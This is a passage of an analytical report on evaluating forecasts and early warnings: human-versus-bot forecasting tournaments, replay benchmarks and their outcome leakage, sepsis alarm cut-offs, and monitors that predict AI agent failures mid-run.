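Metaculus's FutureEval series comes closer to a direct contest between people and bots (automated forecasting systems), because both answer some of the same questions in the same season. The spring 2026 tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April and had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten experienced forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of those questions in a separate tournament. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

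The main comparison is between a team of the ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on questions the Pros did not answer, so the selection could not favor bots that got lucky on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The scores are *spot scores*, which use the forecast in place at one set moment and ignore later updates.

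A spot score fixes when forecasts are scored within each tournament, but comparing the Pros with the bots also requires both tournaments to close at the same time. If either group had even a day longer, it could use an extra day's news. That hardly mattered when the gap between them was 20 points, but it could now that the gap is less than one point.

For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. A negative score means that the Pros did better. If all the questions were yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 would mean about 0.3% less.

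| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The Pros' lead of 0.26 points has a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row is calculated from those two numbers, which imply a standard error of about 3.2 points. Either team could therefore have a real advantage of several points, though the data exclude a gap as large as the 20 points of a year earlier. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

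In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places. A team of the ten best bots almost tied with the Pros in summer, but a team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08.

In the Metaculus Cup, a more public contest, bots and human volunteers answer the same questions, but only the humans can win prizes. On 20 August 2026, during the summer Cup, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten positions. By November laertes led with 1,098.5 points, according to standings published by FutureSearch, a company whose own bot outscored the third-placed human. De Neufville, who has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that the contest is closer to an exhibition than to a strict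 head-to-head test.

Human participation in the Cup also varies widely. In spring 2026 one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 human entrants, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is in the bottom half. Bots keep forecasting throughout a tournament and many people don't, so comparing a bot with everyone who signed up partly measures persistence.

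In the live results available by December 2026, the best bots and the best human teams are statistically indistinguishable, though the strongest individual Pros are ahead of every bot on FutureEval. The Pros had a clear lead as recently as mid-2025. Human performance is not a fixed standard, because the people in these contests may also use AI, as top forecasters already do to find information.

### Hindcast and its Reddit archive

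A live season takes several months to produce a few hundred results, and nobody can rerun it with a different model. Some researchers therefore build *replays*, which are backtests that use a fixed collection of old documents. Because the documents no longer change, a replay avoids the main failures of date-filtered search, but it does not remove what the model learned about the outcomes in training.

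*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses resolved markets from Polymarket and an archive of public Reddit posts. The archive contains about 221,000 posts and 18 million comments from 20 Reddit forums, dated January 2024 to January 2026. Each post and comment has an exact time stamp, and every search or lookup checks that the document was created before the information cutoff. Later edits on the live site do not affect the stored copy.

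Each query goes through a small language model, and search results are ranked by similarity of meaning. Unlike on a live search engine, a page can't rise because people started reading it after the event. But Ye and colleagues removed posts with a voting score below 5 or fewer than three comments. A post written just before the cutoff may have received some of its votes and comments afterward, so later interest could have influenced which posts remained.

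To keep outcomes from leaking through training data, they tested nine open models, from families such as Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, that all predate the period covered by the questions. This is a much stronger protection than telling a newer model to forget what happened. Because the models are older, the results do not show how well current leading models would do.

With access to the archive, eight of the nine models had better Brier scores. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive's Reddit posts helped with sports and awards but hurt on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually predicted that they wouldn't. Models with the archive found fans' enthusiastic posts and wrongly treated them as evidence that a song would reach the top.

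These gains may not carry over to ordinary questions because of how Ye and colleagues chose the markets. They had a language model search the archive for evidence supporting the correct answer, kept only markets with strong evidence, and then balanced the yes and no answers, leaving 216 of 3,427 markets. Because the filter used the outcomes, it probably removed many markets on which Reddit users had been confidently wrong. A forecaster could not have identified those markets in advance.

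The information cutoff also raises the timing problem from the start of this section. Ye and colleagues set the cutoff one day before each market closed, but no later than 31 January 2026, when the archive ends. Since Polymarket usually keeps trading for about a day after an event, a cutoff one day before the close can fall around or after the event. Most of the questions avoid this problem because the archive's end date puts their cutoff well before the close, with a median gap of 23 days across all questions.

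In a separate test with two of the models, Ye and colleagues placed the cutoff at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time between a market's opening and its resolution. The scores hardly changed, so they conclude that the choice of cutoff did not produce the result. This is reassuring, but for any market that resolved after January, cutoffs beyond the end of the archive add no new documents, which could partly explain why the scores hardly changed.

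### Bench to the Future

FutureSearch's Bench to the Future (BTF) uses web pages instead of Reddit posts. The first version (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, *Bench to the Future*, 2025) gave each of several hundred questions its own collection of tens of thousands of pages. The second (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, 2026) has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. The third, BTF-3, had grown to 2,386 questions by late 2026.

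The questions in the second version cover events from October to December 2025. According to FutureSearch, people or software wrote each question and saved the relevant pages before anyone knew the outcome. The questions therefore avoid the implausible details that appear when a model writes them from later news. One example is whether Pakistan would record 35 polio cases in 2025. Each question also has a fixed research window, and the agent sees only pages that existed before the window closed.

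FutureSearch describes this as a guarantee against leaks from the future, but its search tool, RetroSearch, weakens that claim. RetroSearch first sends the agent's query to today's Google, then removes results that are not in the frozen collection and writes new summaries for the rest. Although the text is old, the results are in Google's current order, which can reflect later events, as Wang, Wang and Deng point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026). The same query can also return different results in different runs.

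Training data are a more immediate problem for BTF-3, whose questions start from dates in late April or May 2026. The models on its leaderboard have training cutoffs ranging from June 2025 to May 2026. BTF-3 scores them by combining Brier scores with a similar measure for numerical questions, and lower is better. Claude Opus 5 has the latest cutoff and the best score of any single model, 0.120. Claude Opus 4.8, whose cutoff is in January, is next at 0.132.

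FutureSearch checked whether Opus 5 had seen the outcomes:

- It asked about five events from May 2026, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest. The model got none right, and its recall seemed to fade around March.
- It looked for a larger advantage on questions that resolved close to the training cutoff. The advantage was smaller on those than on questions that resolved six weeks later.
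- It counted near-certain forecasts. Opus 5 made fewer than most of the other models.
- It read the model's reasoning in its biggest wins, and found that the important sources dated from before the question's starting date.

The first two checks are good evidence against widespread memory of the outcomes. The third is weaker because partial memory can greatly improve a score without producing near-certain forecasts.

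FutureSearch acknowledges that none of the checks removes the legitimate advantage of recent knowledge. Opus 5 knew more about the news of spring 2026, which could have helped it search for the right things. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is about 0.011 on the questions both answered, while Zhang and Stadie found gaps as large as 0.061 even when models had no memory of outcomes. The replay can show that Opus 5 forecast these questions better, but not whether it would have done so with training data that ended in January.

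An evaluator who compares several models should therefore use questions that resolved after the latest of their training cutoffs. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models about 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without giving them any documents. They labelled questions that had resolved since 30 June 2025 as "post-cutoff" for every model. That label is wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had training data up to January 2026 according to their own table, so some of the outcomes could have been in that data. There is no clear sign that this helped the model, since its Brier score of 0.189 was worse than those of two of the other three Claude models.

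### Replays that can be rebuilt for a new date

The frozen collections for BTF have to be planned, because someone must save the pages while each question is open. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this with FABench, which can create questions for a past date. Its first release has 287 questions with an information cutoff of 1 July 2026. Agents can search old versions of Wikipedia articles and about 20 million news pages that a separate project had already saved. The system ranks these documents using only text from before the cutoff, so later events can't affect the order.

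Agents can also search the live web, but a second model screens every page first. This model is not given the question or the answer, and checks only whether the text was public before the cutoff. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. This method makes more evidence available than a frozen archive does, but it relies on the screening model to classify pages correctly. Another weakness is that some questions were written by people or agents who could see the outcomes.

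The best agents in FABench roughly matched the Polymarket price on the 54 questions linked to a market, and three did slightly better. That is too few questions to show that they can beat the market. On about a quarter of the 287 questions in total, the agents on average did worse than a forecast of 50%.

Another replay, *FutureSim* (2026), releases its documents gradually. It starts an agent with about 7.1 million news articles and adds another 244,000 over 88 simulated days, so the agent has to update its forecasts as news arrives. Hindcast and BTF, by contrast, mostly measure a single forecast made at a fixed point in time.

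### Fast replays and slow live tests

Replays are useful in practice because they are fast. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes testing a change to its system on the 1,907 questions that BTF-3 contained at the time. Graded answers came back within hours and cost about one dollar per question, or roughly $2,000 in total. In a live tournament, the developers would wait months to learn whether the same change had helped, and by then the news, the questions and the competing bots would be different.

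A replay also makes small differences between systems measurable, because both can answer the same questions from the same documents. FutureSearch's system led the best single model in that test by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003 on 1,810 shared questions. In a live test with 99 questions, the margin would be about 0.013 if the differences varied as much from question to question, so a real lead of 0.010 could easily go undetected.

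Researchers can also vary one thing at a time, including the lead time. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 with two sets of supporting software. The two versions performed equally well on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, one had a Brier score of 0.154 and the other stayed at about 0.145. A live leaderboard that averages over all lead times would not show that the gap appeared at 60 days but not at 30.

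Precise scores can still be biased if the archive is flawed or the system has memorized the outcomes. Developers who test hundreds of changes on the same replay may also tune the system to those particular questions. FutureSearch says this is why it treats live tournaments as the final test, even though it makes most of its improvements using the replay.

The strongest support for replays would be evidence that they rank systems in the same order as live tests. Wildman and colleagues report that their results were comparable to those from forecasts on open questions. FutureSearch's own record is consistent with this, but it is only one case. Its system leads BTF-3, and by November 2026 it was second of 284 in the summer FutureEval bot tournament and 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench. An independent group could provide better evidence by entering many systems in both kinds of test and comparing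 the rankings.

Live rankings are also noisy. FutureSearch ranked first of 163 bots partway through the summer tournament, before laertes moved ahead. In MiniBench, a series of short Metaculus tournaments that start every two weeks, FutureSearch ranked first of 203 in the tournament that began on 7 September and 17th of 407 in the one that began on 19 October. Such changes could come from luck, stronger competitors or different questions, and a single ranking isn't enough to tell which.

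Organisers can shorten the wait for live results only by asking about the near future. FutureX, another live benchmark, issues new questions every week and returns scores about two weeks later. Its results are free of leaked outcomes, but they concern events a few days away. A live test of year-ahead forecasts takes a year, and the model will probably be out of date before the score arrives.

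## Hospital alarms scored before and after doctors act

Hospital alarms give live results much faster than forecasting tournaments, because most of the emergencies they predict happen within hours or days. The models also can't have memorised the outcomes. But doctors and nurses are watching the same patients, and what they do goes into the records the alarm uses.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the record-keeping software that the company Epic sells to hospitals. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

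### How a doctor's suspicion raises the score

Suppose a patient develops a fever, and at 9:00 a doctor suspects sepsis. The doctor orders a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when organs are short of oxygen. At 9:30 the doctor orders antibiotics. All three orders go into the patient's record. At 10:00 the model recalculates the risk. The first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so the score jumps and staff get an alert. By 11:00 the patient's organ function has worsened enough to meet the formal criteria for sepsis.

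The doctor had suspected sepsis an hour before the alert. An evaluator who compares the alert with the sepsis criteria will still record a correct warning with a lead time of one hour. If the antibiotics are already on their way, even a correct alert can't speed them up, and each needless interruption makes staff more likely to ignore the next alert.

Clinicians may judge that a patient needs treatment for sepsis well before the patient meets the formal criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis.

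This leak comes from setting the information cutoff too late. The orders were already in the record when the model used them, so this leak, unlike those in backtests, involves no information from the future. If an alarm is meant to prompt a doctor to act, the cutoff has to come before the doctor acts, not when the patient meets the criteria.

Removing orders from the model's inputs would help only partly, because worried doctors also have staff take more measurements, and those results enter the record too. Earlier treatment can also predict later treatment. In *Tempo* (2025), a data expert reviewed a model that predicted whether intensive-care patients would receive vasopressors, a second-line sepsis treatment, within eight hours. The expert concluded that the model had little clinical value because its predictions depended heavily on earlier treatment, which the doctors already knew about.

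### Three cut-offs at one hospital

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of the Epic model on 77,582 adult hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, or 4.9%. The researchers treated the first order for a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as a sign that doctors had recognised a possible case. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

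They then scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off. The last two columns use the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

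The first row includes scores from after patients had met the sepsis criteria, so much of its accuracy comes from detecting sepsis that was already present. In the last row, the alarm did no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged that early had sepsis, the same share as among all patients. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites the study as a caution about alarms for language models, because these alarms can also look accurate by going off after a failure is visible.

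The model's reliance on doctors' actions is only one possible reason for the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. The earlier cut-off also left it with less data, a median of 22 orders per sepsis patient compared with 79 by the time patients met the sepsis criteria. To separate these causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the difficulty of predicting earlier also explains 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, doctors' orders would account for only the other 0.06. This split is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Whatever the cause, the drop is just as bad for a hospital that wants early warning.

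These figures describe a model that Epic released in 2018. It still performed poorly in 2023, when it gave staff in two county emergency departments a median lead time of zero minutes, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

### Does the newer version hold up?

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Like Kamran and colleagues, they moved the cut-off from when patients met the sepsis criteria to the doctors' first order, here for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

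| Health system | AUROC before the criteria | AUROC before the first order | Median lead over the first order, for patients correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The earlier cut-off lowers the new version's score by at most 0.03, whereas the old version's score fell to chance. The new version also beat the old one on the same patients at every site, so the improvement is real. Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations that were using the new version and more than 100 that still had the old one.

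The high AUROCs partly reflect an easier mix of patients. Kamran and colleagues studied people admitted to hospital, whereas Wong and colleagues included everyone seen in the emergency department, many of whom soon went home. Ranking a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis is easy, but it still raises the AUROC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version and found an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

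Wong and colleagues also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a completed blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable that early. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the model can't give a usable warning for any of them.

The definition of sepsis also depends on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as a case only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as healthy and an alert counts as a false alarm, even though such an alert would have been the most useful. The definition can also favour the model. Staff at the four sites were receiving its alerts, and an alert might have led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient a case. Wong and colleagues found no significant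 change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that feedback by running the model on 198,494 patient visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 without showing clinicians its scores. They used Kamran and colleagues' method and reported no significant loss of accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. But they had already used the time of the culture or antibiotics to define when sepsis began, so the new cut-off could exclude very few additional scores.

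The lactate test is more revealing because it was the first sign that doctors had recognized sepsis in 47% of the Michigan cases. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. But a second measure, which reflects how many flagged patients have sepsis, improved from 0.24 to 0.38. Both changes would make sense if the cut-off had left a smaller group of sicker patients, among whom sepsis is more common and harder to pick out. When Wong and colleagues kept the same patients and moved only the cut-off, their AUROC before the lactate order fell by no more than 0.02. The new version probably identifies some patients before their doctors act, but it is uncertain how large that advantage is among patients who are already seriously ill.

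### Scoring each patient by the highest score

All three studies gave each patient a single score, the highest one before the cut-off. An alert goes off the first time the score reaches the threshold, so the highest score shows whether the patient ever triggered one. But using the highest score worsens the leak through doctors' actions, because one late score can override days of earlier ones. If a patient scores 3 for two days and then 12 after starting antibiotics, an evaluator who counts the whole stay records a 12, the same as for a patient who scored 12 from the first hour.

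A patient's highest score also depends on how many scores the patient receives. In the Michigan data, the median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the others. With a score every 20 minutes, those stays would produce about 800 and 260 scores. If each score had an independent 0.1% chance of a meaningless spike, 55% of the sepsis patients and 23% of the others would have at least one, so the longer stays would make the model look better than it is.

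The bias reverses when the evaluator stops counting scores once a patient meets the sepsis criteria. The median sepsis patient met them after 5 hours, or 15 scores, which reduces the chance of a spike to 1.5%. Patients without sepsis never meet the criteria, so presumably all the scores from their stay still counted. This mismatch could explain part of the old model's fall from 0.87 to 0.62, but the real effect is smaller than in this example because successive scores for one patient are usually similar.

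Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, using models trained on US intensive-care records and tested on 40,132 admissions in Berlin. They gave each patient without sepsis an artificial end point, copied from the onset time of a randomly chosen sepsis patient. Matching the lengths this way raised the AUROC based on highest scores by 0.08.

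Reading one score six hours before the end point caused the opposite problem. For patients without sepsis, the unmatched end point was usually discharge, so they were stable and easy to recognise as low-risk. Matching the end points lowered the AUROC on the US data by 0.14. Do and colleagues prefer to score every hourly prediction by whether sepsis follows within a set number of hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the new version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area. Using each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for every true one. When they compared patients hour by hour after admission and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for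 every true one. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when they simulated a common hospital setting that mutes a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, because early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis silenced the correct alerts that would have followed.

The 0.62 is probably not typical of the new version. Tuttle and colleagues used it without local training, and Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they scored individual predictions over the next four hours. These are still lower than the same sites' AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 based on highest scores.

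### Alarms that come after the first test

Ending the evaluation at the doctor's first order may be too strict. A doctor may order a lactate test as a precaution, get called to another patient, and not start antibiotics for hours. An alarm during that gap could still save time, but this cut-off excludes it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) treats orders as only a proxy for recognition and recommends comparing the alarm with several proxies.

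TREWS, a different sepsis alarm, provides some evidence that later alarms help. *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’* (Adams, Henry and Saria, 2022) examined 6,877 patients, about 70% of whom had a lactate order before the alert. In-hospital mortality was 2.7 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for earlier orders and many other factors.

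This was not a randomised trial. Clinicians who already suspected sepsis may have been quicker both to confirm the alert and to treat the patient, and their orders are an imperfect measure of that suspicion. The estimate also combines patients with and without earlier orders, so the benefit could have come mainly from the 30% whose doctors had not yet ordered a lactate test.

A more lenient test compares alarms with the start of treatment. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) does this for ICUGuardian, an AI agent that recommends interventions in intensive care. Three physicians reviewed 46 of its alerts, 44 of which came before treatment. They judged most of them appropriate, especially those within six hours of treatment. This is encouraging, but a doctor may have suspected the problem and ordered tests well before starting treatment, and reviewing only alerts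 doesn't reveal how many patients the system missed.

The first Epic model would have performed poorly even with a later cut-off. Kamran and colleagues also calculated its AUROC before the first test order (0.49) and before the first treatment order (0.55), so even doctors who had ordered tests but not yet started treatment would have learned very little from its score.

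## Predicting an agent's failure while it is still working

Doctors can change the course of the illnesses that hospital alarms try to predict, but researchers can record an AI agent's run without intervening. They then show a monitor only the part of the recording before a chosen point, have it estimate the risk of failure, and compare the estimate with how the run ended. Repeating this at successively later points shows when a failure becomes predictable. If that happens early enough, an operator could stop or redirect the agent before it wastes computing time or does damage.

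### Confidence during long web searches

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) split up the runs of agents that answer questions by searching the web. They tested five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on three benchmarks. BrowseComp contains questions about facts that are deliberately hard to find, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese equivalent, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level problems. Each model tried each of 646 questions eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per run.

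The agent also stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, with every search or visit. Li and colleagues compared this score with four measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, such as how surprising the text was on average. They calculated an AUROC for each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, then averaged them.

At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than confidence alone.

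By the last step, the agent has an answer and has read whatever evidence it could find for it. The 0.85 therefore mostly measures detection. The agent can often tell that the answer it is about to give is weak, which is useful for deciding whether to try again but gives no warning during the search.

An alarm set to go off whenever confidence was below 90 separated failures from successes much better at the end of a run than halfway through. At the end, it caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged failed. Halfway through, it caught 96% of the failures, but only because it flagged nearly every run. Of those flagged runs, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

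### Why early confidence is a poor guide

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. In one example, the agent's early confidence scores applied to searches it soon abandoned. It had to find a headmaster from the 1940s to the 1960s who had taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, with confidence of 70 and then 65. It next searched for laureates' schools, with confidence of 60 and then 55. It then opened the Wikipedia page of Francis Bartels, the correct answer, and its confidence rose to 85 and eventually 95.

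Agents often change direction during a run. Li and colleagues searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Before the last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and a correct final answer was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after that change, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

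This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Confidence measured five steps after the last change of direction is also measured later in the run, so it might be more informative simply because the agent has read more. An operator couldn't use the pattern directly, because nobody watching a live run knows which change of direction will be the last.

The wording of the confidence question may also matter. In the main experiments, the agent rated how likely its next action was to turn up useful information, rather than how likely it was to answer correctly. Li and colleagues also used two other prompts to have one of the models rate its chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and again found a weak signal that rose sharply at the end. But both prompts specified success along the current path, so an agent that expected to change its approach could honestly give a low number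 and still succeed.

### Halfway is known only afterwards

Li and colleagues cut each run at every tenth of its final length, which is unknown while the agent is still working. Their curve therefore describes finished runs, and an operator could not set an alarm to check the agent at the 50% mark.

Cutting runs at a fraction of their final length can also leak the outcome, as with the WebShop runs that were counted back from the end. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured this leak by rebuilding Automata, a published failure predictor, and testing it on coding agents. Its AUROC was 0.630 when each run was cut at 25% of its length, and 0.566 when each was cut after a fixed number of turns, chosen to show the predictor about as much of the run. The final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614,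 so a leak of length could account for most of the difference.

The confidence scores in *Last Step Matters* don't use run length directly, but the halfway reading comes later in longer runs. If confidence drifts as a run goes on, the reading partly reflects the run's length. The size and direction of that effect are unknown. If it inflated the scores, as it did for Automata, the true early signal would be even weaker.

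### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can get a high AUROC by identifying hard tasks, without detecting anything about how a particular run is going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gave every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9 would get a high AUROC without using any information from the runs.

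There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In one pair, the failure comes from the easy task and the success from the hard one, so it ranks them wrongly.
- In the other 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half.

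The *pooled AUROC*, which uses all the pairs, is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. The *within-task AUROC*, which uses only the 18 pairs from the same task, is 0.50. An operator could use this predictor to help choose which task to give the agent, but not to decide which of ten attempts at the same task to stop.

If w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC.

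In the example, w is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as a benchmark adds tasks, because each failure is then compared with successes from many other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined four collections of repeated agent runs, most of them on coding tasks. In each collection, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared runs of different tasks or by different models. If a monitor improved from guessing to perfect ranking within each task, but ranked runs across tasks as before, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

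The largest collection has 80,036 runs by three old Llama 3 models. The table compares a predictor that reads the current run with one that uses only the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at the task.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the same task, nothing from the current run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
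| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The later rows leave out runs that had already ended, which could distort the trend. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed only runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so information about the particular run does accumulate, though slowly.

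Published monitors did no better early on. EarlyEval, designed to predict failure early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its within-task score was necessarily 0.50. On 67,074 runs by a stronger coding model, its within-task score stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. Even at the end of the run, it was below 0.58, while the pooled score reached 0.77. Classifiers that read the agent's internal states averaged about 0.51 within tasks. Overall, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report scores of 0.50 to 0.55 for early monitors.

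Failures were also harder to predict for more capable agents. Among 17 models in one collection, the within-task score was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only an association. If it holds more generally, results from older agents will overstate how well monitors work on current ones.

### How accurate a monitor must be before stopping a run pays

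Stopping a failing run saves the tokens it would still have used, but stopping one that would have succeeded loses a solution and wastes the tokens already used on it. To find out when the savings outweigh the losses, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks each policy solved.

Choosing the right tasks was the best use of the budget. With 2 million tokens for one set of 500 tasks, a policy that used another model's success rates to decide what to attempt solved 162, while one that took the tasks in order solved 53.

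In the next test, on 250 tasks from a second model, the rebuilt Automata monitor could stop runs after five turns. Adding it to the task-choosing policy reduced the number of solved tasks by an average of 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, a difference that could be due to chance. Using only the monitor led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than using only the policy. The comparison used each task's average cost from the complete records, which a user wouldn't have for new tasks.

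To find the break-even point, the study replaced the real monitor with simulated ones set to different within-task AUROCs. Stopping runs began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor's mistakes were concentrated on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. In another collection, even a perfect monitor didn't increase the number of tasks solved with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and it helped only at 25 million. This is probably because the policy attempts mostly easy tasks when the budget is small, so there are few failing runs to stop.

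These thresholds apply only to an operator who wants to solve as many tasks as possible per token. Someone trying to stop an agent from deleting a customer database might accept a much less accurate monitor, because a false alarm does little harm compared with losing the data.

Stopping runs can also work if the monitor waits longer. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that reportedly cut token use on coding tasks by 14.6% to 20.4% while wrongly stopping 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It raises no alarms during the first 20 steps and uses the results of tests the agent runs, so it acts when more of the outcome is visible.

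### PrefixGuard's early warnings

The strongest evidence for early warning comes from *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Its monitor converts each step into a short record of the action, the tool and the result, then sorts that record into one of 16 or 32 learned categories. A small neural network updates its estimate of the risk of failure after every step. Training requires only the final outcome of each run as a label, so nobody has to label individual steps.

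Huang and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each horizon. A monitor with a horizon of three estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within three more steps, while one with an unlimited horizon estimates the chance that it will fail at all. They set each alarm threshold aiming to flag no more than 10% of successful runs. In the table, the lead is the share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs. Missed failures count as zero.

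| Benchmark | Failures caught, three-step horizon | Lead | Failures caught, unlimited horizon | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 100% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
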